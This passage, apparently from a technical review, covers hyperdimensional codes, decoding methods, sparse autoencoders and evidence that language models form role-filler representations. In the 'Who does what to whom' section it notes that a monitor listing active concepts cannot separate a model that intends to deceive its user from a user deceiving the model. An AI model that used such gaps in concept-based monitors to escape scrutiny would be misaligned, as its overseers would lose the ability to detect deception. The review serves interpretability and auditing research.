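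The most favourable result for designed codes comes from Errahmouni Barkam and colleagues, who used gradient-based attacks with full access to the model. Their hyperdimensional classifier was on average 19.9 per cent more robust than the convolutional network. But in one attack they allowed changes of 0.03 per pixel against the network and only 0.01 against the hyperdimensional classifier, arguing that the resulting noise was equivalent. They also attribute much of the robustness to an encoder based on sines and cosines, which makes gradients less useful to an attacker. Making gradients less useful can hide a weakness without removing it. With two simpler encoders, accuracy under the strongest attack was 21 and 24 per cent lower.

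The encoder matters for ordinary noise as well. *Encoding Robust Topological Signatures for Hyperdimensional Computing* (2026) reports that when noise was added to images, pixel-based classifiers put most of the images into a few classes, a failure called mode collapse. It argues that bundles are stable when bits of the vectors flip, and proposes encoding shapes that survive image corruption instead of encoding raw pixels.

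*Lipschitz-based robustness estimation for hyperdimensional learning* (Yeung, Errahmouni Barkam and colleagues, 2025) expresses the distinction between the code and its encoder as a formula. For a classifier with two classes, the formula divides the difference between an input's two class scores by the fastest rate at which that difference can change as the input changes. No perturbation smaller than the result can alter the prediction. The rate depends on the encoder. Tuning an encoder for robustness on images of the digits 1 and 2 improved test accuracy up to a point, then reduced it.

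Yeung and colleagues proved this only for classifiers without a neural network in front, but they explain how to extend it to classifiers with one, by multiplying the encoder's maximum rate of change by the network's. If the network can stretch a small change in an image tenfold, the guaranteed safe distance shrinks to a tenth, however well the code tolerates flipped bits.

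## Decoding with a known codebook and with an unknown one

Designed codes store information as a weighted sum of directions, h = Wf, and trained networks are usually assumed to do the same. Someone reading a designed code has the vector h and the codebook of directions W, and needs to find the list of weights f. Someone reading a trained network can collect h for as many inputs as they like, but has to estimate both W and f. Crowding and computing time are the main obstacles when the codebook is known, but a reader who has to estimate the codebook may find it hard to tell whether an answer is right.

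### Decoders for sums

Kleyko and colleagues compared ten decoders on noiseless sequences of k symbols drawn from a codebook of N, each sequence stored as a vector with 500 coordinates. Each position has its own shifted copy of the codebook, so the stored vector is a sum of k of the kN possible vectors.

The simplest decoder applies the clean-up step from the country record to each position in turn.

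Regression decoding keeps this one-step procedure but multiplies the vectors used for reading by the inverse of the stored vectors' expected covariance matrix, so that directions with a lot of crosstalk count for less. For a random code, one can calculate this matrix from the codebook without training data. The correction helps a lot with 5 symbols but hardly at all with 100. The number of possible vectors may explain the difference. Fifty positions with 5 symbols each make 250 possible vectors, which fit into 500 dimensions without any being a linear combination of the others, so a linear readout can separate them completely. With 100 symbols, five positions already use up all 500 dimensions.

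Explaining away starts by guessing the item at every position. It then rereads each position after subtracting the guesses for all the others from the stored vector, and repeats this until the guesses stop changing. Subtracting a wrong guess adds an item to the vector instead of removing one, so a simple count suggests that subtraction helps only if more than half of the guesses are right. In the experiments, accuracy did collapse when too many of the first guesses were wrong.

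Matching pursuit subtracts only the guess with the largest gap between the best and second-best scores, which serves as a measure of confidence. It then keeps that guess fixed and rereads the remaining positions. This works for longer sequences and fails more gradually, but the number of readings grows with the square of the sequence length rather than linearly.

The LASSO, the sparse optimisation method mentioned earlier, decodes all the positions together. It balances matching the stored vector closely against keeping the sum of the weights' absolute values small, which suits a sequence where only one weight in N should be nonzero. The decoder then picks the largest weight at each position.

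Hybrids of the LASSO, regression and matching pursuit did best. The table gives the information recovered, in bits per dimension.

| Symbols in the codebook | Previous best | Best hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.20 | 1.40 |
| 15 | 0.85 | 1.34 |
| 100 | 0.60 | 1.26 |

With 100 symbols, each position carries about 6.6 bits, so the improvement amounts to reading about 95 symbols perfectly instead of 45. But the hybrids need several orders of magnitude more operations than simple lookup. The difference is even greater for someone who wants only one symbol, since lookup can read it by itself and the hybrids have to decode the whole sequence. An auditor who checks the same role in every vector would probably use lookup and keep the vectors uncrowded.

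### Taking a product apart

If someone guesses five items in a bundle and three are right, the guess clearly resembles the bundle, so a reader can tell that it is partly right. But if the stored vector is a product of four unknown factors and someone guesses three correctly and one incorrectly, the product of the guesses is no closer to the stored vector than a random vector would be.

Unbinding works when all the factors but one are known, as in the currency query. When none is known, the reader faces the exponential search described earlier. This happens, for instance, when a network represents each object in a picture as a product of colour, shape and position. *Resonator Networks outperform optimization methods at solving high-dimensional vector factorization* (Kent, Frady and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of four codebooks of 100 vectors each, which allow 100 million products.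 Trying them in turn would take 50 million attempts on average, and storing them all at 10,000 coordinates each would take 125 gigabytes.

Resonator networks search many combinations at once. Suppose c = a ⊙ b ⊙ d, with one factor from each of three codebooks. The network keeps an estimate of each factor, which starts as the sign of the sum of that factor's whole codebook and so resembles every entry about equally. To update the estimate of a, it

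1. multiplies c by the current estimates of b and d,
2. takes the dot product of the result with every vector in a's codebook,
3. adds up those vectors, each weighted by its dot product, and takes the sign.

It then updates b using the new estimate of a, then updates d, and repeats the cycle until the estimates stop changing. Each estimate is a bundle of candidates, so the multiplication in the first step tests every pairing of candidates for b and d at once.

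With 100 vectors in a codebook, the starting estimate scores only about 0.08 against each of them. With two factors, the right entry scores 0.08 in the first round, well above the typical noise of 0.01 at 10,000 coordinates. With three factors, it scores 0.08², or about 0.006, which is below the noise, so the network has to go through poor estimates until one happens to be good enough for the next rounds to improve on.

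A resonator network may never find a good factorisation. Kent and colleagues saw some runs cycle endlessly and others wander without settling. The optimisation methods they compared always settled, but often on a wrong answer. A resonator network nearly always finds the right factors as long as the number of combinations is within its limit, and *Resonator networks for factoring distributed representations of data structures* (2020) reports that this limit is almost two orders of magnitude higher than those of the alternatives. Kent and colleagues attribute the advantage to the network having few wrong answers on which it can settle.

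The limit grows with the square of the vector's length, so doubling the length allows four times as many combinations. With four factors, this lets each codebook grow by only 41 per cent. Users also restart runs that fail. *Hypervectors from Optical Disorder* (2026) allows up to six attempts of 80 rounds each, and defines capacity as the number of combinations at which half of the trials succeed, so the other half still fail at capacity. When there is no noise, a failure is easy to notice because the recovered factors should multiply back to exactly c.

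Similar vectors also make decoding harder. *Coupled Inference in Diffusion Models for Semantic Decomposition* (2026) describes a resonator network as several linked Hopfield networks, which are memories that settle on stored patterns. If a codebook is too large or its vectors are too alike, a Hopfield network can settle on a pattern that isn't in the codebook. For random vectors, this happens above about 0.138 entries per coordinate, or 1,380 entries at 10,000 coordinates. The graded codes that designers use for numbers give nearby numbers very similar vectors, so they suit this method poorly. Kent and colleagues describe a variant that corrects for overlaps within a codebook. They found that it could help with correlated vectors but did not claim that it always does.

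### Codes built to be taken apart

Raviv (2024), in *Linear Codes for Hyperdimensional Computing*, changed the codebook rather than improving the search. When signs are written as bits, multiplying them becomes XOR, as in the binary spatter code. A linear code is a set of bit vectors in which the XOR of any two members is also a member. To build one, the makers might draw seven random basis vectors for colour and use all 128 of their XOR combinations as the colours, then do the same for three other attributes. A product of one symbol from each attribute is then the XOR of some of the 28 basis vectors. Finding which ones means solving linear equations for 28 unknown bits instead of searching 268 million combinations.

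The answer is provably correct if no basis vector is a combination of the others. Raviv's program usually finished in under a second, while a benchmark implementation of resonator networks often took several minutes just to list the codewords. Random linear codes also have overlaps about as small as those of ordinary random codes, so they can hold a comparable amount.

This structure makes mistaken bindings harder for a reader to notice. The product of two colours in a linear code is exactly a third colour, so the lookup succeeds and the reader has no reason to doubt the result. With an ordinary random code, the lookup would fail because the product resembles nothing in the codebook.

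Noise is a bigger problem, since the equations hold only for an exact product. Recovering even one noisy codeword from a random linear code is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known or expected. Bundles of products are also difficult to separate. Raviv's method limits the search to a small part of the codebook, but the search within that part is still exhaustive.

*Efficient Vector Symbolic Architectures from Histogram Recovery* (Deng and Raviv, 2025) shows that a more structured code solves much of this. The code combines two standard error-correcting codes, Reed–Solomon and Hadamard. In a number system with 64 elements, for example, each symbol is a polynomial of degree three or less, which gives 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, symbols. Each polynomial is recorded as its values at 64 points, and each value is written as one of 64 mutually orthogonal sign vectors of length 64, so a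 symbol has 64 × 64 = 4,096 coordinates. Two different polynomials agree at no more than three points, so no two symbols overlap by more than 3/64, or about 0.047.

The decoder reads each block of 64 coordinates in a bundle separately. The sign vectors within a block are orthogonal, so their dot products with the block count how many of the bundled symbols take each value at that point. Rounding these counts to whole numbers removes the noise completely if it averages less than half a unit per coordinate. The last step is to find the set of polynomials that would produce the resulting 64 histograms. Deng and Raviv prove that their algorithm finds this set within stated limits, even if some of the histograms are wrong. They also give an example just outside those limits in which two different sets of symbols produce identical histograms, so no decoder could tell them apart.

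This code also has a stronger worst-case guarantee. Its small overlaps alone ensure that simple lookup can read every set of 11 symbols, while the comparable guarantee for a random code with a million symbols in 4,096 dimensions was five. These guarantees apply only to vectors close to the code, so if a trained network produces the vectors, someone still has to check that its errors stay within the permitted noise.

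### Estimating the dictionary

An SAE has to do without a codebook. It contains many units, called latents, each with one vector uᵢ for detecting a feature and another, dᵢ, for writing it back. Given an activation vector h, it computes

zᵢ = ReLU(uᵢ·h + bᵢ)

ĥ = b₀ + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …

and training adjusts all the vectors and biases to minimise

|h − ĥ|² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ|dᵢ|.

The first term measures how badly the SAE reconstructs h, and the second penalises using many latents. The LASSO makes the same trade-off, but the SAE also learns the dictionary, and it computes the weights in a single pass through the detectors instead of searching for them. The factor |dᵢ| prevents training from lowering the penalty just by shrinking zᵢ and lengthening dᵢ. The TopK variant drops the penalty and keeps only a fixed number of the strongest latents.

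In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with about 1, 4 and 34 million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic language model. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on each token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65 per cent of the variance. But 65 per cent of the latents in the largest SAE were dead, meaning that they never fired on a sample of ten million tokens. That left about 12 million latents in use.

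Good reconstruction can't ensure that the vectors dᵢ match the network's own feature directions, because any invertible mixing of the features can be offset by the inverse mixing of the directions, leaving h unchanged. SAEs therefore rely on sparsity to single out one dictionary, in the hope that only the right directions allow such short lists of active latents.

In *From superposition to sparse codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) argue for this hope in three steps. First, under certain assumptions, a network trained to classify its inputs represents a linear transformation of the variables behind the data. Second, if those variables are sparse enough and the transformation roughly preserves distances between sparse vectors, sparse coding can recover the variables, though not their order. Third, since nobody knows the true variables, measures of interpretability serve as a check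 on the result.

Each step depends on conditions that are hard to verify in a language model. The first requires that training has reached the best possible solution and that no two settings of the variables give the same activations. The second uses the kind of compressed-sensing guarantee that normally assumes W is known. For the case where W is unknown, Shi and colleagues review a proof that one SAE variant finds the right features if the activations follow a particular statistical model. They also review an analysis by Cui and colleagues in which the best possible SAE finds them only when the features are extremely sparse.

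### Tests with a known answer

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) created artificial activations from 3,200 features, each a random direction in 100 dimensions, with 20 features present on average. They gave each sparse autoencoder (SAE) the correct number of latents and sparsity. When all the features were equally common, three of the four SAE designs explained about 67 per cent of the variance but found almost none of the directions (one matched 3 of the 3,200). The fourth design, TopK, found 99.9 per cent of them.

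This code is so crowded that, by the earlier formula, crosstalk would be about 44 per cent of a feature's strength even for a reader who had the true directions. TopK's success proves that the data still contained enough information to identify the dictionary, so the other designs failed because of how they used that information.

In a more realistic version, some features were thousands of times rarer than others. All four designs explained 71 per cent of the variance, but TopK found only 43 per cent of the directions and the other three found 7 to 9 per cent. Nearly all the directions found belonged to the most common features. An SAE can miss a rare feature with little effect on its average error. This is a problem for auditing, because the rare features may well be the ones that matter.

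### When the best score goes to the wrong dictionary

Some failures would remain even with perfect training, because a wrong dictionary can achieve a lower loss than the right one. The clearest case is absorption, where a latent for a general feature stays inactive whenever a more specific feature is present. Suppose the direction w₁ stands for "starts with S" and w₂, orthogonal to it, for the word "short", so that w₂ never appears without w₁. An SAE with the right dictionary represents "short" with two active latents, for a penalty of 2λ. Another SAE could store w₁ + w₂ as the output of its second latent and leave the first inactive for this word. Its reconstruction would be just as exact, with a penalty of only √2λ, or about 1.41λ.

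Chanin and colleagues, whose work Shi and colleagues review, found this in an SAE for Gemma 2 2B, an open model from Google. A latent for words beginning with S generally worked well but did not fire on "short", where a latent specific to that word fired instead. Across many SAEs, absorption rates reached about 35 per cent, by a measure that depends on several hand-set thresholds. Someone who checked only the examples on which the S latent fired most strongly would not notice that it missed "short".

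Splitting is the opposite problem, in which several latents share one feature. Makelov and colleagues used data with two round clusters in 100 dimensions, so two latents would have been the natural answer. But a randomly constructed dictionary of 1,000 latents had a lower loss than the best dictionary of two. Some splits in real models may reflect real distinctions, but finding a split in a larger SAE doesn't prove that it does. SAEs that are too small instead merge features that tend to occur together.

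It is also unclear whether any one SAE size gives the right units. Leask and colleagues trained a second, small SAE on the 49,152 directions of an SAE for GPT-2. The second SAE explained 55 per cent of the variance in these directions, using about four latents for each, which suggests that many of the original latents were combinations of simpler ones.

Dictionaries can also vary between training runs. Leask and colleagues found that 94 per cent of the latents in one SAE with 3,072 latents had a reasonably close match in another trained from a different random start, or seed. Other training objectives gave different features from one seed to the next. One kind of SAE known for its stability was stable because every run started from the same point. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the stable latents carried most of the useful information. The unstable ones responded mainly to rare surface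 patterns, and together they covered much the same subspace in every run. Two readers with different SAEs might therefore agree about the subspace that some features occupy but disagree about the features themselves.

### How much do the learned directions matter?

Since no one has the true dictionary of a language model, researchers judge SAEs by indirect scores. Korznikov and colleagues tested these scores by training SAEs in which each output direction had to stay close to its random starting point, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. The table compares the main results for these SAEs with those for ordinary ones.

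| Test | Ordinary SAE | Restricted SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of written descriptions of latents | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Accuracy of detecting a concept from a single latent | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact while leaving others intact | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The restriction still leaves each output direction considerable room to change, because a unit vector with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction can have a component of 0.6 in another direction. In the model the researchers used, which has 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically overlap by only 0.02, so a component of 0.6 is more than enough for a latent to pick out a real feature. When they froze the output directions, the explained variance fell to 0.58 and the editing score to about 0.6. Training could still adjust the detectors in both versions, so a latent could learn when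 to fire even though its output direction was largely random.

The result still weakens the scores as evidence. In one comparison, fully frozen directions detected concepts as accurately as learned ones, probably because some of the tens of thousands of latents will track almost any concept by chance. Written descriptions are only slightly more reliable. In an older study that Shi and colleagues review, people found a pattern in the top examples for 82 per cent of random directions in a language model and 80 per cent of its actual coordinates, compared with 14 per cent of random sets of sentences. Korznikov and colleagues present their result as a criticism of the tests, not a verdict on SAEs. In at least one harder test, where Makelov and colleagues tried to control a model's behaviour by editing a few latents in a known circuit, SAEs with frozen directions did markedly worse than those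 with learned ones.

There is also good evidence that SAEs find something real. Templeton and colleagues found a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge that responded to pictures of the bridge as well as to text about it, although the SAE had been trained only on text. Many other latents responded to the same concept in different languages, and changing their values changed the model's output as expected from their descriptions. Klindt and colleagues review earlier work on word vectors in which replacing a standard compressed code with a sparse one raised precision on a human test of interpretability from 46 to 92 per cent.

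Comparing networks provides a different kind of support. If two networks store the same features along unrelated random directions, standard linear measures of similarity fall to roughly the number of dimensions divided by the number of features, or about 0.1 with ten features per dimension. Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026) derived this in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* and confirmed it in simulations. They then found that the SAE latents of different pretrained models were more alike than the models' raw activations. We would expect this if SAEs undo some of the mixing, but it doesn't show that each latent is a unit the network uses.

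### What a codebook leaves to check

A designed code has none of the problems of a learned dictionary. Its designers assign "dollar" one vector, which can't split into several, absorb "currency" or change with the random seed. Two auditors with the same codebook, recipe and decoder will get the same reading.

A known codebook also makes the remainder after decoding informative. Without noise, subtracting the correctly decoded items from a bundle should leave nothing, so anything left was written outside the code. With an SAE, the remainder could come from features it missed, dense structure that no short list could capture, or poor fitting. It can't safely be ignored, since Marks and colleagues found that removing the unexplained part of the residual stream severely disrupted the circuits they were studying.

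The codebook doesn't guarantee that the labels are true. If a trained encoder controls when the "dollar" vector is written, it may learn to write it for any price in any currency. Lookup would still return "dollar" with a perfect score, and only a comparison with the inputs would reveal the mistake. Labels for SAE latents need to be checked against the inputs in the same way.

A clear reading also doesn't show that later layers use the symbol. An Anthropic study reviewed by Shi and colleagues found that a component's size can be a poor guide to its influence. The researchers split the vectors for various concepts into a part that the model was poised to put into words and a remainder. The first part held 6 to 7 per cent of the variance. Yet swapping it for the corresponding part of another concept's vector brought that other concept into the model's top five answers in 59 per cent of trials,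 compared with 5 per cent when the remainder was swapped. Trained layers reading a designed code might also respond mainly to a small component that lookup treats as noise.

Testing what a vector represents takes interventions in either case, but they are easier to plan with a known codebook. A codebook of 1,000 symbols gives an auditor 1,000 labels to check, each with an exact vector to remove or exchange. The largest SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet has about 12 million live latents, and someone has to propose a label for each before testing it.

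## Whether trained networks already use role-filler codes

The makers of a designed code choose its roles, its fillers and its binding rule. If ordinary training produced much the same kind of code, there would be less reason to build binding into a network. Anyone trying to read the network would then mainly need to work out the codebook it had already formed. To test whether this happens, researchers have mostly fitted role-filler codes to the activations of trained networks, at first small ones that copied lists of digits and more recently large language models.

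### Replacing the encoder

McCoy, Linzen and colleagues (2018), in *RNNs implicitly implement tensor-product representations*, studied recurrent networks with two halves. An encoder reads up to six digits and turns them into one vector of 60 numbers, and a decoder writes the digits out again from that vector. To find out how the vector holds the digits, they fitted a tensor product code to it:

h ≈ M(r₁⊗f₁ + r₂⊗f₂ + …)

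Here f₁ is a vector for the first digit, r₁ is a vector for its position, and r₁⊗f₁ is their outer product. The matrix M turns the sum of the digits' outer products into 60 predicted activations. Training adjusts M and the digit and position vectors until the predictions are close to the real activations.

The researchers then removed the encoder and gave the decoder the predicted vectors, without retraining either part. If the decoder still outputs the right digits, the predicted vectors contain all the information it needs.

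The experimenters have to decide how to define a position. For a network that copied its input, counting positions from the left gave the correct output 87 per cent of the time, counting from the right 11 per cent, and counting from both ends 99 per cent. A control that recorded which digits occurred but not where almost never worked. For a network that reversed its input, counting from the left worked 6 per cent of the time and counting from the right 99 per cent. For a network that sorted its digits, a task that doesn't depend on input order, the control without positions reached 89 per cent. So these networks formed role-filler codes when the task required them, with roles that suited the task. But networks that both read and wrote in two directions matched none of the six schemes the researchers tried.

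McCoy and colleagues also tried two other binding rules on the network that reversed its input. The table gives the share of correct outputs.

| Binding rule | Length of role and filler vectors | Positions from the right | Positions from both ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor product | 20 | 99.3% | 99.6% |
| Circular convolution | 20 | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Circular convolution | 60 | 96.4% | 6.6% |
| Multiplying coordinates | 20 | 61.7% | 38.6% |
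| Multiplying coordinates | 60 | 99.2% | 99.3% |

With longer vectors, multiplying them coordinate by coordinate, as Multiply-Add-Permute does, worked as well as the tensor product and needed about a fifth as many parameters. Circular convolution's score of 6.6 per cent looks like a failure of training rather than of the rule, because a scheme that counts from both ends can ignore one end and so could have reproduced the fit that scored 96.4 per cent.

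We can't tell from the table which rule the network uses. Both of the other rules compress the outer product in a fixed linear way that the matrix M can reproduce, so a tensor product fit will succeed whichever of the three the network uses.

The results for sentences were much weaker. McCoy and colleagues fitted codes to four networks that turned English sentences into vectors, and on most tests a code that ignored word order did about as well as one that included positions. An exception was the test of judging whether one sentence follows from another. For one of the networks, a classifier gave the same answer for the fitted vector as for the real one 76 per cent of the time when the roles were places in a syntax tree, against 58 per cent without roles. The researchers suspected that the networks' training tasks had rarely required them to track structure.

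### The same test on language models

Predicting text does require structure, and McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, found much better fits in seven language models. These models produce a vector for every token, so they began with the vector for the full stop, which comes last in the sentence. They trained a separate network to reconstruct the sentence from this vector, then gave that network fitted vectors instead.

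For simple sentences such as "The spy helped the poet", it reconstructed every sentence from the fitted vectors. For more complex sentences, it did better with fitted vectors than with real ones. At the middle layer of GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI, it got 96 per cent of sentences right from fitted vectors and 71 per cent from real ones. The researchers conclude that the model contains an imperfect role-filler code, which the fit cleans up. That may be so, but the fit starts from the correct words and positions, so it could also be restoring details that the real vector had lost.

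A further experiment avoids this problem by running GPT-OSS itself on the fitted vectors. The model did six tasks: arithmetic, syllogisms, predicting the output of short programs, and three kinds of sentence rewriting. At every layer, the researchers replaced the vectors of all the input tokens that varied between examples with the fitted ones. The best fits came from assuming that each token's vector encodes that token and all earlier ones, with task-specific roles such as "adjective describing the object". With these fits, accuracy fell by at most 2.36 percentage points on any task.

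The fit describes how the model stores its input, but not how it computes with that input. For 7 + −6 × 3, each term in the fitted sum depends on a single symbol, so the model still has to multiply −6 by 3 using separate terms.

The model also responded to changes in single terms. Subtracting the term for 3 in −2 + 3 × −4 and adding one for 8 should change the answer from −14 to −34, and edits of this kind worked 97.8 per cent of the time. The researchers could also move "polite" from the object of a sentence to its subject by changing its role. Across 31 kinds of edit, the average success rate was 90.3 per cent. Editing a word's own vectors was usually enough to change the word. Changing a role worked much less well unless they also edited the vectors of other tokens, so information about structure seems to be spread more widely than information about words.

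Even so, a good fit might not involve binding. If the fitted vectors are long enough, every combination of role and filler can have its own direction. "Cats as subject" and "cats as object" would then be unrelated features, and the fit would be an ordinary weighted sum of feature directions. McCoy and colleagues therefore left some combinations out of the fitting. For example, the fitting data might include lists with the letter C in any position but the third, and the fit would then be used to predict the vector for a list with C in third place. If the model stored combinations as unrelated features, predictions could do no better than guessing which leftover letter belongs in which leftover place, which is right one time in six when there are three unseen combinations. The fits beat this baseline for nearly every network and task, though GPT-OSS doing arithmetic was one of the exceptions.

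This is good evidence that the models build their vectors from reusable parts, but it doesn't mean they can recombine those parts as freely as a designed code allows. Multiply-Add-Permute can bind any role to any filler, including new pairs. Trained networks often fail on new pairs. In one earlier study, networks trained on sentences where "hedgehog" appeared only as the subject often made mistakes when it was the object. McCoy and colleagues suggest that training may give a network well-structured vectors only for the combinations in its training data.

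A reader also learns less from these fits than from a codebook. The experimenters supplied the roles, which they could do because every input followed a known template. Nobody has a list of roles for ordinary text. Earlier work showed that a fit can learn its own roles, but only on a small artificial task. So if training already provides binding, a designer would mainly be adding the codebook.

### One filler, several directions

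Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, asked whether a role-filler code could explain the success of several standard methods for reading networks. They fitted such codes to models' vectors for sentences of the form "the actor will see the chef". The codes explained over 90 per cent of the variance in models built to turn text into vectors, but little more than 60 per cent in some language models.

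They then used each fit to build other tools without further training. For example, they made a linear probe for the subject by undoing the matrix M, unbinding the subject role, and comparing the result with each known filler. These probes were about as accurate as trained ones, and in small recurrent networks both kinds did badly at the same positions. The decoder in those networks still produced the right output from the fitted vectors 99.97 per cent of the time on average, so this is another case where a failed linear probe doesn't mean that the information is missing.

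They also built an SAE with one latent for each combination of role and filler. It explained 98 to 99 per cent of the variance in the language models' vectors, far more than some of the fits did. But the SAE had an easier task, because it only had to reconstruct a vector it was given, while the fits had to predict the vector from three words.

The construction illustrates Wattenberg and Viégas's 2024 warning that relational codes could mislead methods for finding features. With 77 occupations that can be subject or object, and five verbs, this SAE needs 159 latents, while the underlying code consists of 82 word vectors and three roles. With 50,000 words and 20 roles, the same code would produce a million latents. The list of latents doesn't show that "doctor as subject" and "doctor as object" share a filler, so someone who found only the first and switched it off might believe they had removed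 the model's representation of doctors.

### Who does what to whom

A monitor that only lists active concepts can't distinguish a model that intends to deceive its user from a user who intends to deceive the model, because both cases involve the same concepts in different roles. In *A Bag of Concepts?*, Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026) tested whether three language models contain information about these roles, and where. They used sentences such as "the doctor treats the nurse" and "the nurse treats the doctor", in several grammatical constructions.

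They focused on what Anthropic researchers call the workspace, the small part of a model's activations that it is poised to put into words. To find it, they used a method that gives each word in the vocabulary the direction that, on average, makes the model more likely to output that word. The table shows how accurately a linear probe at the end of the sentence identified an entity's role. Guessing would give 50 per cent.

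| Read from | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma-3-12B | Gemma-3-27B-IT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole residual stream | 98.9% | 97.5% | 97.8% |
| Everything except the workspace | 98.4% | 94.9% | 97.4% |
| Random subspace as small as the workspace | 64.3% | 58.9% | 59.0% |
| Workspace | 58.7% | 57.3% | 57.4% |

This is consistent with the role-filler fits, which used the whole residual stream. The roles are mostly outside the part that is easiest to translate into words. Removing the workspace's ten most active directions at the entity's own token did harm binding in Gemma-3-27B-IT, where accuracy on questions about roles fell from 99 to 74 per cent. The other two models showed no damage that was clearly specific to binding. Dawlah and colleagues also failed to change binding by pushing activations along a fitted role direction, but that result is hard to interpret because a separate check on their editing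 method failed in all three models.

The high scores in the table come from probes that had seen the same pair of entities in training. When the researchers trained a probe on some pairs and tested it on another, accuracy at the end of the sentence fell to about 28 per cent, below chance. One might take this as evidence against a shared "agent" role, but a tensor product code would also make such a probe fail. Write a and p for the agent and patient roles. Swapping the doctor and the nurse changes the vector by

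(a⊗doctor + p⊗nurse) − (a⊗nurse + p⊗doctor) = (a − p)⊗(doctor − nurse).

For a teacher and a student, the change is (a − p)⊗(teacher − student). The dot product of the two changes is |a − p|² times the dot product of (doctor − nurse) and (teacher − student). If those two differences are unrelated, the dot product of the changes is close to zero, and a probe trained on one pair would perform at chance on the other, even though the roles are identical. This does not explain the reversal, which Dawlah and colleagues attribute to the way they set up the probe.

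Language models may also bind items by adding vectors instead of multiplying them. In 2024, Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt proposed that models use binding IDs, vectors that act as matching tags. If a text says that Ann lives in Paris and Bob lives in Rome, the model adds one tag to its vectors for Ann and Paris and another to those for Bob and Rome. It can then answer a question about where Ann lives by finding the city with the same tag. Dawlah and colleagues cite this work as showing that one can recover from the full residual stream which items are bound together.

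Added tags work only as long as the tokens keep separate vectors. Adding up all four vectors gives

Ann + Paris + Bob + Rome + 2 × (first tag) + 2 × (second tag),

and the sum is the same if Ann lives in Rome. So added tags alone can't explain how a single full stop can hold a whole sentence with its words in the right order. A model could well use tags across tokens and something closer to true binding within a token. If so, a reader would need to know both.

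### Attention as unbinding

Tags also need a mechanism that finds the matching one, and in a transformer this is probably attention. Each token supplies a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ, and a later token compares its query q with all the keys. In the simplest version of attention, the result is

(q·k₁)v₁ + (q·k₂)v₂ + …

Storing the sum of vᵢ⊗kᵢ as a tensor product and unbinding it with q gives this result, with the keys as roles and the values as fillers. McCoy and colleagues note that researchers drew this connection between transformer memory and tensor products in 2021.

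Standard attention gives a cleaner reading than the simple version because it applies a softmax, which takes the exponential of each dot product and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the right key scores 1 and 99 others score 0.1 each. If the values are unrelated and equally long, the simple version returns the right value plus crosstalk of about the same size. Multiplying the scores by 10 and applying a softmax gives the right value 98.8 per cent of the weight and shrinks the crosstalk to about 0.1 per cent of the answer. The softmax therefore partly serves the purpose of clean-up in a designed code.

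"Approximate unbinding" is therefore an accurate description of what attention computes, but it is weak evidence about the codes that training produces, because the same algebra holds for a transformer with random weights. Standard attention also keeps a separate key and value for every token and never forms the sum of vᵢ⊗kᵢ, so the capacity limits for a single vector don't apply to this memory. They do apply to the residual stream, where the results are added.

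Showing that keys act as roles would require finding keys that stay much the same when the filler changes. McCoy and colleagues cite a 2024 study that found evidence that GPT-2 uses parts of its architecture as a role-filler account predicts, but they leave open how networks build the vectors that their own fits describe. Attention is one possible way. Each attention head multiplies what it retrieves by its own fixed matrix before adding the result to the residual stream. This is the matrix binding described in an earlier section, with the head as the role.

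### Translating activations into a designed code

One can also train a network to translate activations into a designed code and then read that code, instead of predicting activations from symbols. Bronzini, Nicolini and colleagues (2025) did this in *Hyperdimensional Probe* for six language models with 355 million to 109 billion parameters.

They used analogies such as "Denmark : krone = Mexico : peso", and stopped the text just before the last word. From the final token they took the activations of the middle to last layers, grouped them into five clusters of similar vectors, and added up the cluster averages. An encoder with 55 to 71 million parameters then turned the result into 4,096 signs. Its target was a Multiply-Add-Permute record,

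sign(Denmark ⊙ krone + Mexico ⊙ peso),

built from a codebook of 2,996 random vectors, one for each concept. To read the output, the researchers multiplied it by a concept from the text, such as "Mexico", and looked for codebook entries that scored above 0.1. Chance overlaps at this length are typically about 0.016, so this threshold is safe, and a perfect record would give "peso" a score of about 0.5.

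The best encoder, for Llama 3.1 8B, reached an average cosine similarity of 0.89 with the targets and got 94 per cent of the signs right. These scores overstate its success, because when the researchers fed in randomly permuted activations, the output was nearly constant and close to −1 but still scored 0.50 and 75 per cent. This is probably because the sum of two sign vectors is zero in half its coordinates. If the software turns those zeros into −1, three quarters of every target is −1, and an encoder that always outputs −1 will score exactly 0.50 and 75 per cent. On this reading, the real activations reduced the share of wrong signs from 25 to 6 per cent.

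For the main test, Bronzini and colleagues changed the wording to "Denmark is to krone as Mexico is to". The probe recovered the missing concept in 83 per cent of cases on average, ranging from 69 per cent for GPT-2 to 89 per cent for Llama 3.1. It found no concept in 12 per cent of cases. Two controls with Llama 3.1 show that the probe depends on its input. It recovered the target in 8 per cent of cases when the researchers permuted the activations, and in 10 per cent when they queried the output with concepts unrelated to the text.

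The controls don't show whether the answer came from the language model or the encoder, because the new wording used the same pairs of concepts as the training examples. An encoder that found only "Mexico" and "currency" in the activations could have learned to add "peso" itself. This would help explain why the probe found the answer so much more often than the models gave it. On average, the right word was the models' first choice in 35 per cent of cases and among their top five in 62 per cent. In about 2 per cent of cases, the probe returned a concept that belonged with the key in a different kind of analogy, which the researchers take as a sign of memorised pairs.

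The same doubt affects the comparison with two other methods, because neither had learned from the answers. Reading the models' own word predictions at the same layers recovered 54 per cent of the targets. The ten most active latents of an SAE recovered 46 per cent, and the 100 most active recovered 82 per cent, though with many unrelated concepts mixed in.

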